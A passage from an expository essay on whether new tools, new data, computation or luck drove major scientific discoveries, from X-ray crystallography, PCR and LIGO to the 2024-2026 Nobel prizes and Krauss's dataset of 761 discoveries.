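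The structures of large molecules took much longer to solve. Calculating a structure requires both the brightness of each spot and its phase, meaning how far the waves are out of step, but a photographic plate records only the brightness. Max Perutz started work on haemoglobin in 1937, and in 1953 he showed that attaching heavy atoms to the protein changed the spots in a way that revealed the phases. He shared the 1962 chemistry prize with John Kendrew, who had solved the structure of a related protein, myoglobin. In 1952 Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling took an X-ray photograph of DNA with the cross-shaped pattern typical of a helix. James Watson and Francis Crick built their model of the double helix in 1953 using X-ray measurements from Franklin's laboratory and what chemists already knew about DNA. They could not have built it without the measurements, which did not by themselves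 show how the two strands paired.

### Cryo-electron microscopy

X-ray crystallography works only on molecules that form crystals, and many proteins crystallize poorly or not at all. An electron microscope can image single molecules, but its beam destroys them and its vacuum dries them out. The physicist Ladislaus Marton complained about the damage in 1934, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Development of Cryo-Electron Microscopy* (2017). From the 1940s biologists protected their specimens with a heavy-metal salt, but the images showed at best a molecule's outline.

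One way to limit the damage was to take very faint pictures of many copies of a molecule and average them. Because the noise in each picture is random, averaging *N* pictures improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √*N*, so ten thousand pictures improve it a hundredfold. In 1975 Richard Henderson and Nigel Unwin did this with thin protein crystals, in which the molecules are already lined up. Loose molecules lie at all angles, so researchers must work out each one's orientation before averaging the pictures. From the mid-1970s Joachim Frank developed mathematical methods and software that aligned the images and sorted them into groups showing similar views.

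The remaining difficulty was that freezing a specimen keeps the water in but can form ice crystals, which scatter electrons strongly and can distort the molecules. Very fast cooling turns water into a glass instead, though theory predicted that the necessary speed was practically unattainable. In 1980 two chemists made glassy water from tiny droplets. The next year Jacques Dubochet and Alasdair McDowall sprayed water onto a carbon film and plunged it into liquid ethane or propane at about −190°C. By 1984 Dubochet's group had photographed viruses in a thin layer of glassy water.

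In 1990 Henderson and his colleagues published the first high-resolution structure from a frozen specimen. They averaged millions of molecules in a thin crystal and used several microscopes around the world, because each had faults. Five years later he calculated that about 10,000 images of loose molecules should be enough to show their atoms. For almost two more decades, the main obstacle was the camera. Digital cameras added noise by converting the electrons into light, so many researchers still used film. New detectors that recorded electrons directly became widely available in 2012 and 2013. They were also fast enough to record a short video of each specimen, which let software correct for its movement. Researchers soon determined the atomic structures of smaller molecules that nobody had crystallised, including an ion channel called TRPV1.

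The first major results therefore came almost thirty years after Dubochet's virus pictures and almost eighty after Marton's complaint. Henderson's theory predicted how well the microscope should eventually work, but it could not predict what any particular protein would look like.

### The polymerase chain reaction

The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, is a technique for copying a chosen stretch of DNA. Before PCR, a single human gene was hard to study because it makes up a tiny part of some three billion pairs of chemical letters. Biologists could multiply a gene by putting it into bacteria, but this was slow.

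Kary Mullis made short strands of DNA for other scientists at Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company. In *The Polymerase Chain Reaction*, Mullis (1993) describes how he got the idea for the technique while driving to his cabin one Friday night. Harvard's *Mullis PCR Invention* dates the invention to 1983. Mullis was planning a test for single-letter mutations and wondering how to remove leftover DNA building blocks that would spoil it. He considered letting an enzyme use them up before the real test. He then saw that this preliminary step would double the amount of the DNA he was interested in, and that he could repeat it.

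In PCR, heat first separates the two strands of DNA. As the mixture cools, two short synthetic strands called primers attach to them, one at each end of the target. An enzyme called DNA polymerase then extends each primer by copying the strand it is attached to. Each round roughly doubles the number of copies, so thirty rounds can turn one copy into about a billion.

Mullis's first experiment, in September, failed. He had hoped to avoid repeated heating and cooling, so he heated human DNA once, added the enzyme and left the tube at 37°C overnight. PCR worked on 16 December, when he cycled the temperature and chose an easier target, a fragment of a small ring of bacterial DNA. The heat destroyed the enzyme, so he had to add more in every round. Cetus later switched to a heat-resistant enzyme from a bacterium that lives in hot springs, which allowed a machine to run all the rounds unattended.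 In 1985 Randall Saiki, Mullis and their colleagues published the first major application, a test for sickle-cell anaemia.

Of the five tools, PCR is the one that somebody could most plausibly have invented by reading. Mullis said that other people had already carried out every step. He searched the library and found no record of anyone combining them, but in 1971 Kjell Kleppe, Har Gobind Khorana and their colleagues had described copying DNA repeatedly with two primers, though they did not show that it could produce large quantities. Even so, Mullis found that most of his colleagues thought of reasons the idea would fail, and only an experiment could show that they were wrong.

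Mullis's account also suggests that more knowledge does not always help. The obvious way to remove the leftover building blocks was with another enzyme, but he believed, as most biochemists did, that heat could not permanently disable that enzyme afterwards. This was false under the conditions he needed, and he says that if he had known, he might have taken the obvious route and missed PCR. A machine that had read the original papers carefully would not have made his mistake. It might have solved his small problem and stopped there, or it could have reached PCR by connecting that problem with Kleppe's paper.

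### The LIGO detector

Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916. They stretch space in one direction while squeezing it in another, and physicists measure their strength by the strain *h* = Δ*L*/*L*, the change in a length divided by the length itself. Weiss (2017), in *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, I*, estimates the strain from a moving mass *m* at a distance *R* as roughly

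*h* ≈ (*Gm*/*Rc*²) × (*v*²/*c*²),

where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant, *v* is the speed of the mass and *c* is the speed of light. For two trains colliding 300 kilometres away, *h* is about 10<sup>−42</sup>. Einstein concluded that the waves would never play a significant role in physics. Far heavier and faster objects, such as pairs of black holes, can produce a strain of about 10<sup>−21</sup> on Earth.

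The American physicist Joseph Weber tried to detect gravitational waves with large aluminium bars that would ring as a wave passed. In 1969 he reported several signals a day. If they came from the centre of our galaxy, the galaxy would have been turning matter into gravitational waves fast enough to use itself up within a few million years. About a dozen groups started to develop similar detectors, but nobody could confirm his results. The bars were about a million times less sensitive than they needed to be.

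Weiss thought of a different detector, an interferometer, when students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked him to explain Weber's experiments. Two Soviet physicists had published a similar idea in 1963. In an interferometer, a laser beam splits in two and travels along two arms at right angles. Mirrors send the light back, and the operators adjust the arms so that the returning beams cancel. A gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, so some light gets through. With arms 4 kilometres long, the change is about a thousandth of the width of a proton, or about a trillionth of a wavelength of light. To measure it, physicists had to shield the mirrors from ground vibrations about a trillion times larger than the signal.

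In 1974 Weiss lost the military funding for his first prototype, and reviewers at other agencies doubted that the method could work. A group in Germany built interferometers of 3 and then 30 metres and showed that performance improved with size as expected. Caltech and MIT proposed the full detector in 1989. According to Barish (2017), in *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, II*, construction ran from 1994 to 1999 and cost almost $300 million. The team then spent more than a decade improving the detector and made six observing runs, but found nothing. They had expected that they would probably need a second version. In it, each mirror hung from four pendulums in series, on a platform that sensed ground movements and counteracted them. This made the detector about 100 times more sensitive at low frequencies, so it could detect sources 100 times farther away, in a million times the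 volume of space. It detected gravitational waves on 14 September 2015, within days of starting and almost a century after Einstein predicted them.

LIGO was built to detect gravitational waves, which theory had predicted in unusual detail. Astronomers already had indirect evidence for the waves, because two neutron stars discovered in the 1970s were spiralling together at the rate relativity predicted. Many of the physicists expected LIGO's first signal to come from a similar pair. It came instead from two black holes, each about 30 times as massive as the Sun and considerably heavier than astronomers had expected such black holes to be.

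### The tape that isolated graphene

Graphene is a single layer of carbon atoms, and graphite, the material in pencil leads, is a stack of such layers. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov, physicists at the University of Manchester, wanted very thin pieces of graphite to study its electrical properties. They tried filing crystals down, but this did not work. According to a New York Times article quoted in a blog post, *new nobel laureates in physics* (2010), a technician then showed them how microscopists cleaned graphite by peeling off the top layers with adhesive tape. Microscopists threw the tape away, but Geim and Novoselov wanted the thin layers of graphite stuck to it.

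The layers in graphite hold together weakly, so repeated peeling with tape splits a flake into thinner and thinner ones. The physicists transferred the flakes to a silicon wafer thinly coated with oxide. If the oxide is the right thickness, even a single layer of graphite changes the colour of the surface enough to be visible under an ordinary microscope. This mattered as much as the tape, because the physicists had to find a few one-atom-thick flakes among thousands of thicker ones. Clegg, a science writer, dates the isolation of graphene to 2003. The first major paper appeared in 2004 and showed that a voltage could control how well the thin flakes conducted electricity.

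Theorists had known about graphene for decades. In 1947, Philip Wallace calculated how electrons would behave in a single layer as a step towards understanding graphite, but many physicists doubted that a separate sheet would be stable. Geim and Novoselov were looking for thin graphite and found a way to make it in someone else's cleaning routine, which makes this a Mertonian discovery in Yaqub's terms. In the Nobel Prize interview *Andre Geim*, Geim called graphene the success in a "series of very many failures".

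### What was known in advance

In these cases, new tools did not always lead to unexpected discoveries. LIGO's builders knew what signal they were looking for and how small it would be, and they spent decades reducing noise. Laue and his colleagues were trying to learn what X-rays were, and ended up with a way of locating atoms that none of them had been looking for. The graphene group had a modest aim and adapted an existing laboratory technique.

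These discoveries also differ in how much reading and calculation could have contributed. A reader in 1983 had nearly everything needed to propose PCR. A reader in 1970 could have outlined a detector like LIGO, and much of the later work on noise was calculation, but confirming gravitational waves still required building a detector. A reader in 1911 could have suggested Laue's experiment by comparing the estimated size of X-ray pulses with the spacing of atoms in crystals, and might have explained it better than he did. The theory of graphene had already been published, but microscopists threw away the used tape and had little reason to publish an account of it. Cryo-electron microscopy needed so many separate improvements that no single proposal would have been enough.

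### Do ideas or tools drive science?

Historians and scientists have argued about whether new ideas or new tools matter more. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. In his account, anomalies accumulate until some scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and a revolution replaces it. His best-known examples, such as the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's, are changes in concepts.

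The physicist Freeman Dyson disagreed with this emphasis in *Imagined Worlds* (1997). Besides quantum mechanics, he counted six major concept-driven revolutions in the past five hundred years, which he associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein, and about twenty driven by tools. In his view, new concepts explain old things in new ways, while new tools lead to discoveries that then need explaining. His leading examples of such tools were the telescope and X-ray diffraction in biology.

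Dyson's numbers are an expert's impression and should not carry much weight. He gave no rule for deciding what counts as a revolution or what drove it, and several cases could be credited to either a tool or an idea. The double helix, for example, depended on both X-ray photographs and Watson and Crick's idea about how the bases pair. Dyson also made Kuhn sound more one-sided than he was, since Kuhn discussed Röntgen's discovery as an unexpected finding that forced physicists to reconsider their earlier experiments.

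In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian of physics Peter Galison described theorists, experimenters and instrument builders as partly independent communities, each with its own skills and traditions. In his account, major changes in theory and in instruments need not happen at the same time. The communities still cooperate, often by agreeing on how to use a result without agreeing on what it means. One of his main examples is the cloud chamber, which Charles Wilson developed to reproduce clouds and other weather effects in the laboratory. Physicists adopted it to study particles, and by 1911 Bragg was citing its pictures as evidence about X-rays.

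Galison's account fits these five tools better than an account in which ideas and tools compete. Gravitational-wave detectors changed completely between Weber's bars and LIGO, though the theory changed little. Researchers in other fields used direct electron detectors before biologists put them in microscopes. X-ray diffraction kept working while physicists changed their minds about what X-rays were.

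A common reply to Dyson is that instruments depend on theory too. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that nobody can interpret a reading without relying on the theories behind the instrument. At LIGO, for example, physicists used relativity to decide how sensitive the detector had to be, compared its output with several hundred thousand waveforms calculated in advance, and inferred the masses of the black holes by fitting the signal to the theory. Theory can also mislead people who read an instrument's output. In 2013 Henderson warned users of cryo-electron microscopy that software can produce Einstein's face from pure noise if it aligns enough noise images to a picture of him and averages them.

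The reply is correct, but an instrument can still produce evidence that does not depend on the theory. LIGO's team also searched for any unusual burst of energy, without assuming what a merger should look like. Barish reports that the 2015 signal exceeded 4.6 standard deviations in this generic search, compared with more than 5 in the search that assumed a merger. The evidence that something had passed through both detectors was therefore strong without the calculated waveforms, although the claim that it was a pair of black holes depended on them. Laue's experiment is a stronger example, because the spots appeared even though the theory behind it was wrong.

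## The nine science prizes of 2024 to 2026, sorted by what each required

The discoveries described so far are famous partly because they make good stories. To reduce that bias, this section covers every physics, chemistry and medicine prize from 2024 to 2026, whatever its history. The nine prizes were for work done between the early 1980s and about 2020.

The table sorts the nine prizes by which of the four requirements (texts, data, computation or new measurements) was still missing just before the discovery. A finding counts as unexpected if it surprised the people who made it. The sorting is this reference's own, not the Nobel committees', and several rows are open to dispute.

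| Prize | What the researchers sought | Was the key finding unexpected? | New tool | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 2024: neural networks | Networks that store and learn patterns | No | Became a technique | Computation |
| Chemistry 2024: protein design and structure prediction | Proteins with chosen shapes; the shapes of natural proteins | No | Became techniques | Computation, with existing data |
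| Medicine 2024: microRNA | How two genes time a worm's development | Yes | None | New measurements |
| Physics 2025: macroscopic quantum tunnelling | Quantum behaviour in an electric circuit | No | None, apart from a purpose-built circuit | New measurements |
| Chemistry 2025: metal-organic frameworks | Ordered crystals made of linked molecules | No | None | New measurements |
| Medicine 2025: peripheral immune tolerance | Cells that restrain the immune system; the gene behind a disease in mice | No, though the mice arose by chance | None | New measurements |
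| Physics 2026: cosmic neutrinos | High-energy neutrinos from space | No, though the first two appeared in a search for others | Used a new instrument | New measurements |
| Chemistry 2026: mirror-image molecules | How a catalyst's purity affects its product; a reaction that amplifies one form | Unclear for Kagan, probably not for Soai | None | New measurements |
| Medicine 2026: optogenetics | How an alga senses light; a switch for nerve cells | No | Became a technique | New measurements |

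### The two prizes for computation

John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 physics prize for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. In 1982 Hopfield described a network of simple units, each either on (+1) or off (−1), that could recall a whole pattern from a damaged copy. The connection *w<sub>ij</sub>* between units *i* and *j* is positive if the two usually match in the stored patterns and negative if they usually differ. Hopfield borrowed a formula for the network's energy from the physics of magnets:

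*E* = −½ Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>* *s<sub>i</sub>* *s<sub>j</sub>*,

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the state of unit *i*. Each unit switches only if that lowers *E*, so the network settles into a low-energy state, which is usually one of the stored patterns. Hopfield used simulations to find out how many patterns would fit, and recall broke down once there were more than about 15 for every 100 units. Hinton and his colleagues later added randomness and a way for the network to learn its connections from examples. None of this required a new measurement of the physical world.

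Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and was trained on structures that experimenters had already published. The other half went to David Baker, who worked in the opposite direction, starting with a shape. In 2003 his group drew one that nobody had seen in nature and used software to search for a chain of 93 amino acids that would fold into it. The researchers then made the protein, crystallised it and found with X-rays that its backbone typically lay within about 0.12 nanometres of the design. Both advances required a better method of calculation, but Baker's group needed the X-ray measurement to confirm that its calculation was right.

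### MicroRNA

Victor Ambros and Gary Ruvkun won the 2024 medicine prize for discovering very short strands of RNA that control genes. They were studying *lin-4* and *lin-14*, two genes that set the timing of development in *C. elegans*, the worm in which Fire and Mello later explained RNA interference. Ambros had found that *lin-4* suppresses *lin-14*. His group narrowed *lin-4* down to a small piece of DNA and found that it still worked after they altered the parts that might have coded for a protein. The gene's product was a strand of RNA only about 22 letters long, rather than the expected protein.

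Ruvkun's group had meanwhile found that *lin-4* acts on *lin-14*'s messenger RNA after the cell has made it, and that the effect depends on a stretch near the messenger's end. In 1992 Ruvkun and Ambros exchanged unpublished sequences and saw that the short RNA could pair with several places in that stretch. They published in 1993. Many biologists thought the effect was peculiar to worms until 2000, when Ruvkun's group reported a second such RNA that occurs in both worms and humans.

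Each of the two sequences took years of laboratory work to obtain, and neither had been published. A computer given both could have matched them instantly, but one that only read the literature would not have had access to either.

### The prizes of 2025

John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis won the physics prize for experiments in the mid-1980s on a circuit with a Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a thin insulating layer. Current can flow through the junction without any voltage, and an energy barrier keeps the circuit in that state. The circuit can escape if heat pushes it over the barrier or if it tunnels through, as quantum mechanics allows. The rate of escape by heat is roughly proportional to exp(−Δ*U*/*kT*), where Δ*U* is the height of the barrier, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so heat should cause almost no escapes near absolute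 zero. They cooled the circuit and found that the escape rate levelled off instead. They also found that the circuit absorbed energy only in particular amounts, "just as predicted by quantum mechanics", according to the Nobel announcement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Francis Halzen wins 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2026). The theory had already been published, and the hard part was keeping out stray electrical noise, which can look like tunnelling.

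The chemistry prize went to Susumu Kitagawa, Richard Robson and Omar Yaghi for metal-organic frameworks, crystals in which metal ions and carbon-based molecules form a scaffold with large holes. Business Day's *Nobel chemistry prize honours pioneers of molecular sponges* (2025) reports that a piece the size of a small sugar cube can have as much internal surface as a football pitch. According to Chemistry World, the three men came to the subject from different directions. Robson got the idea in the 1970s while preparing wooden ball-and-stick models for students. The positions of the holes in the balls determined what anyone could build, and he wondered whether molecules would link up in the same way. His first frameworks, published in 1989, were fragile. In the 1990s Kitagawa showed that gases could flow in and out of such a crystal, and Yaghi made one that stayed intact when empty. The idea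 needed no new data, but chemists had to make the crystals to learn which would hold together.

Shimon Sakaguchi, Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell won the medicine prize for showing how the body stops its immune cells from attacking it. Earlier researchers had removed the thymus, the organ in which T cells mature, from mice three days after birth. They expected weaker immunity, but the mice's immune systems attacked the mice's organs. Sakaguchi suspected that some T cells normally hold the others back. In 1995 he reported that such cells carry a surface protein called CD25, and that mice given only T cells lacking CD25 developed autoimmune disease.

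Brunkow and Ramsdell started from a strain of sickly mice that had appeared by chance in the 1940s at a Tennessee laboratory that studied radiation. Their search for the mutation in the 1990s was entirely deliberate. They narrowed it down to a region with 20 candidate genes and found it in the last of the 20 they checked. They published in 2001 and named the gene *Foxp3*. Sakaguchi and others soon showed that it controls the development of the cells he had found.

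### IceCube

Magnetic fields bend the paths of charged cosmic rays but not of neutrinos, so a neutrino's direction can show where it came from. But neutrinos are hard to detect because they pass through almost everything, including the Earth. A neutrino that crosses a distance *L* of ice has a probability of roughly *nσL* of hitting something, where *n* is the number of protons and neutrons per unit volume and *σ* is the effective target area of each. At 100 TeV, about fifteen times the energy of a proton in CERN's largest collider, this probability is only about one in 100,000 for a kilometre of ice.

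Physicists could therefore estimate how large a detector they needed. Halzen's lecture slides, *Bruno Pontecorvo Prize*, give an expected 10 to 100 cosmic neutrinos a year above 100 TeV in a perfectly efficient detector of one cubic kilometre. At lower energies, neutrinos that cosmic rays create in the Earth's atmosphere hide the ones from space.

A tank that size would have been too expensive to build, but natural ice could serve instead. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026), Francis Halzen first proposed in 1988 using the ice at the South Pole. When a neutrino shatters an atomic nucleus in ice, some of the fragments travel faster than light does in ice and produce a faint blue glow, which BBC Science Focus' *This hidden ice base is mining the Antarctic for ghostly cosmic particles* compares to a sonic boom. Sensors in the ice can record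 the glow, and its timing shows the neutrino's direction. Two Soviet physicists had already suggested in 1984 looking for radio waves from neutrinos in Antarctic ice. A well-read physicist could have proposed a detector like IceCube, as Halzen, a theorist, did.

Nobody could look up how clear the deep ice was. In the early 1990s Halzen and his colleagues melted holes with hot water and lowered strings of sensors into them for AMANDA, IceCube's predecessor. Light travelled more than twice as far before the ice absorbed it as in the clearest ice tested in a laboratory, so the published laboratory values would have made the project look less promising than it was. But between 800 and 1,000 metres down, tiny air bubbles scattered the light so much that it was useless for working out directions, which could have ruined the project. The team drilled deeper and found extremely clear ice below about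 1,350 metres. International Business Times Australia's *Francis Halzen Wins the Physics Nobel for an Antarctic Ice Observatory* (2026) reports that Halzen said after the announcement that few people had thought the project would work, himself included.

Construction of the IceCube detector ran from 2004 to 2010, according to the Swedish Polar Research Secretariat's *IceCube*. The detector has 5,160 sensors on 86 cables, spread through a cubic kilometre of ice.

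In 2012, physicists found the first two cosmic neutrinos while searching two years of data for neutrinos of around a million TeV, which the most energetic cosmic rays should produce. They found none at that energy, but two events of about 1,000 TeV stood out. They then searched the same data for lower-energy events, excluding any that set off the detector's outer sensors first. A charged particle from the atmosphere normally sets off those sensors on its way in, whereas a neutrino leaves no trace until it collides with something. They found 26 more events, for a total of 28. They had expected about 11 from the atmosphere, and the difference was a little over four standard deviations. Physicists usually require five before they claim a discovery, and another year of data took the result past that level.

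### Optogenetics

Neuroscientists wanted something like optogenetics long before they had it. They could see which parts of the brain were active during a behaviour but could not show that a particular type of cell caused the behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *Medicine Nobel goes to scientists who can ‘control brain using light’* (2026), Francis Crick suggested making nerve cells respond to light, though he admitted the idea was far-fetched.

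The missing piece came from research on *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga that swims towards light. In the early 1990s Peter Hegemann wondered how it could respond within milliseconds, much faster than the human eye. In the eye, the protein that absorbs light passes the signal through several others before a current flows. Hegemann proposed that in the alga a single protein both absorbed the light and opened a channel for charged particles. Others were sceptical, because no known channel responded to light on its own. But Dieter Oesterhelt had already found a related protein in another microbe, where it pumps protons out of the cell in the light, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Karl Deisseroth*.

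Hegemann could not isolate the alga's protein because it was unstable outside the cell's light-sensing spot. Around 2000, Japanese researchers published sequences of the alga's genes, and Hegemann's group found two that resembled genes for known light-sensing proteins. This step needed only existing data, but the two candidates still had to be tested. Georg Nagel then put each gene into frog eggs. When he shone light on the eggs, a current flowed, so both proteins were channels, as Hegemann had predicted. The more useful one, channelrhodopsin-2, opened within 0.2 milliseconds.

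Hegemann and Nagel published this result in 2003 and proposed using the protein to trigger electrical signals in other cells. Gero Miesenböck had already made nerve cells respond to light in 2002 with a different method, but it required three fruit-fly genes, as a diagram from the Japan Prize Foundation shows, and the light opened the channels only indirectly. Karl Deisseroth asked Nagel for the DNA, and in 2005 his group reported that flashes of blue light made rat nerve cells fire with millisecond precision. Several other laboratories were pursuing the same idea, so other people who had read the 2003 paper could evidently have taken this step.

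They still had to try it, because channelrhodopsin works only when attached to retinal, a molecule related to vitamin A. The group found that the nerve cells already contained enough. Otherwise, researchers would have had to supply retinal to the brain, which would have made the method much less convenient. In 2007 Deisseroth's group put the gene into one type of cell in a mouse's brain, ran an optical fibre through a hole in the skull and used light to move the animal's whiskers.

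Whether optogenetics counts as serendipity depends on which step you consider. A neuroscientist might well call it a lucky find, because nobody studying how algae swim was looking for a way to control brains. But Hegemann predicted the channel before anyone found it, and he and Nagel suggested the use almost as soon as they had the protein.

### Mirror-image molecules

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Living things build proteins from only one form of each amino acid, and a drug may work in one form and not the other. Chemists measure the imbalance in a mixture as the enantiomeric excess, (*R* − *S*)/(*R* + *S*), where *R* and *S* are the amounts of the two forms. It is 0 when the amounts are equal and 1 or −1 when only one form is present.

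Chemists can favour one mirror-image form of a product by using a catalyst that itself has mirror-image forms. They generally assumed that the excess of one form in the product would be proportional to the excess in the catalyst. In 1986 Henri Kagan and his colleagues tested three reactions with partly pure catalysts and found that the two were not proportional. One explanation is that catalyst molecules work in pairs. If the molecules pair at random and pairs containing both forms are inactive, a catalyst with excess *e* gives a product with 2*e*/(1 + *e*²) of the maximum excess. A catalyst with an excess of 50 per cent then gives 80 per cent of the maximum, rather than the expected 50. In other reactions the mixed pairs are more active, and the product is less pure than expected.

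Kenso Soai went further and made a reaction in which the product is its own catalyst. The physicist Charles Frank had worked out in 1953 what such a reaction might do. Suppose each form promotes its own production at rate *k*, and the two forms destroy each other at rate *m*. Then d*R*/d*t* = *kR* − *mRS* and d*S*/d*t* = *kS* − *mRS*, and it follows that

d ln(*R*/*S*)/d*t* = *m*(*R* − *S*).

In 1995 Soai reported a reaction that increases the excess of whichever mirror-image form is more common. The excess grew from 2 per cent to 88 per cent after several rounds. In 2003 his group started from about 0.00005 per cent and reached more than 99.5 per cent in three rounds. The reaction shows that chemistry can amplify a tiny imbalance, but it is unlikely to be how life acquired its handedness, because water destroys one of the ingredients.

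It is hard to tell whether Kagan was surprised. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026) states that he produced a greater excess than chemists had thought possible. But one of his co-authors, Claude Agami, already had evidence that two catalyst molecules took part in one of the three reactions, which gave the team a reason to look for the effect. Soai's case is somewhat clearer, because the Academy describes him as having designed his reaction and Frank had predicted its general behaviour, though Soai may still have been surprised by how well it worked. Frank's theory could not be used to work out which chemicals were needed. Chemists were still arguing about the reaction's mechanism decades later, so nobody could have calculated the result reliably beforehand.

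### How firm the totals are

Seven of the nine prizes needed new measurements, and none needed only a fresh reading of published texts. Some of the totals would change considerably if the doubtful rows were classified differently.

| | Main sorting | If doubtful rows move |
|---|---|---|
| Needed new measurements | 7 of 9 | 4 to 8 |
| Key finding unexpected | 1 of 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Used or became a new tool | 4 of 9 | 4 to 5 |

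The first total rises to eight if Baker's X-ray test counts as part of his discovery, as it probably should for anyone who thinks a design is only a guess until someone makes it. It falls to four if we count only what researchers needed to have the idea, not what they needed to confirm it. Tunnelling in circuits, neutrinos from space and Robson's frameworks would then drop out, because theory or known chemistry had already suggested each of them. A machine without a laboratory might have proposed those three, but it could not have confirmed them.

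The number of unexpected findings is the least certain of these counts. MicroRNA is the only clear case. The total rises to five if one also includes Kagan's result, the chance origin of the sickly mice, the two neutrinos found during another search, and the use of an algal protein in brains. Each of these four fits some published definition of serendipity. Even then, four of the nine prizes involved no important accident, so chance played a smaller role than the famous stories suggest. The count of new tools would change only if one included the specially shielded circuit in the tunnelling experiment.

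Nine cases are too few to give a reliable percentage. If they were a random sample, with seven of the nine requiring new measurements, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent. They are not a random sample, since the committees may try to vary the subjects they honour from year to year. Both prizes for computation came in 2024, so counting only 2025 and 2026 would give six out of six for new measurements. The nine cases also cannot show whether computation is becoming more important, because the prizes do not follow the order of the discoveries; Hopfield published his network three decades before IceCube detected its neutrinos.

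What was missing then may be available now. Brunkow and Ramsdell spent years finding a mutation that a laboratory today could probably locate in days by sequencing the mouse's whole genome and comparing it with a healthy mouse's. Software would do most of that work, but somebody would still have to keep the mice and take the sample.

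## Counts across all prize-winning discoveries

Counting every prize-winning discovery avoids relying on famous stories or on nine recent prizes, but someone has to read hundreds of papers and decide how to label each one. *Redefining the scientific method* (Alexander Krauss, 2024) describes such a dataset. Krauss, who works at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, argues in later articles and a book, *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), that new tools lead to major discoveries much more than luck does.

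### How Krauss built his dataset

The dataset contains 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022. Krauss added 228 major discoveries that came before the prizes or never won one, for a total of 761. He took the 228 from seven books that each list the 100 greatest scientists or discoveries across all fields and periods. Titles such as *Quantum Leaps* and *100 Scientists Who Shaped World History* suggest that several of these books, which he calls textbooks, are popular works, whose writers may have preferred discoveries with a good story. The Nobel discoveries include those in economics, so his percentages are not exactly those for physics, chemistry and medicine.

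For each discovery, Krauss recorded what the researchers had done, relying mainly on the paper that announced it. *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) gives the fullest version of his rules.

| Label | When Krauss applied it |
|---|---|
| Observation | The paper describes collecting observational data |
| Experiment | The researchers ran an experiment |
| Hypothesis test | They stated a possible explanation and examined it, rather than exploring |
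| New tool | Someone had developed the tool recently, and the researchers were the first to apply it to their problem |
| New field | A Google Scholar search for "field of" the subject returns at least 25 results, and publications call the scientist its founder |

Krauss's rule for new tools matters most to his argument, and it is loose. It does not define "recently" in years. A tool can also count as new when it is new only to the problem, because he includes tools that were extended, combined or borrowed from another field, as well as newly invented ones.

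Krauss also counts mathematics and statistics as tools. He reports that researchers used statistical methods in 62 per cent of all 761 discoveries. In *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field's influential empirical methods*, Krauss (2024) makes the same argument about economics, where the new tools include econometrics, randomised trials and game theory. Since these tools are not physical instruments, even if he is right that new tools produce discoveries, this does not show that new physical instruments do.

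### Prizes for work without experiments or observations

Krauss found that 82 per cent of the Nobel discoveries involved an experiment, 95 per cent involved observation and 5 per cent involved neither. About 96 Nobel discoveries therefore had no experiment, and about 27 of those had no observation either. Of all 761 discoveries, 75 per cent involved an experiment, 94 per cent involved observation and 6 per cent involved neither.

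Most of the 18 per cent of prize-winning discoveries that involved no experiment still required observation, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a machine without a laboratory could have made them all. Krauss's examples include pulsars and the accelerating expansion of the universe, which astronomers could not have found without telescopes. He also classes the double helix as involving no experiment, although it depended on X-ray measurements from Franklin's laboratory.

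The 5 per cent of discoveries that involved neither experiment nor observation are a better guide. They include Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes, Feynman diagrams (a way of organising calculations in particle physics) and the Nash equilibrium (a game theory concept that won an economics prize).

Even so, the 5 per cent figure could be too low, because some papers counted as observational, such as the one on the double helix, used data that other people had collected, and a machine could have done that too. The figure could also be too high if a discovery has to be confirmed as well as conceived. Penrose published his proof in 1965 and shared the 2020 physics prize with two astronomers who had tracked stars around a massive dark object at the centre of our galaxy.

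Two of the nine prizes from 2024 to 2026 were for computation, a larger share than in Krauss's count. However, nine prizes is a small sample, and the two counts use different criteria. Krauss's rules would presumably classify Baker's work as experimental because his group tested its designed protein with X-rays. The earlier table classified discoveries by what had been missing, so it put Baker's work under computation.

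### Method discoveries

Krauss classifies 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries, or 28 per cent, as method discoveries. The other 384 are experimental or theoretical findings. Method discoveries were more likely than the others to involve experiments and to open a new field.

*Three paths to a Nobel Prize in chemistry* (2024), by CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that indexes chemical research, sorted the chemistry prizes from 1984 to 2023 into three groups. Tools and techniques accounted for 50 per cent of the prizes, basic understanding for 37.5 per cent and widely useful applications for 12.5 per cent. The share for tools and techniques is much higher than Krauss's 28 per cent, but the two figures do not necessarily conflict, because CAS covered one field over a shorter period and counted prizes rather than discoveries. The categories also leave room for judgement. Before metal-organic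 frameworks won in 2025, CAS had listed them as a possible winner for applications, but one could equally call them a contribution to basic chemistry.

Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, extends the argument to more than 350 scientific fields and finds that a new tool made each of them possible. But about a quarter of these fields are defined by their tool, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography. Laser physics could not have existed before the laser, so these cases are true by definition and aren't evidence for the argument.

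### The ten most productive tools

Krauss also picked out ten tools that contributed to the most later Nobel discoveries, at least four each. He converted the cost of each prototype into 2025 dollars. When a row lists two people, the age is their average.

| Tool and year | What it does | Maker and age | Position and training | Prototype cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
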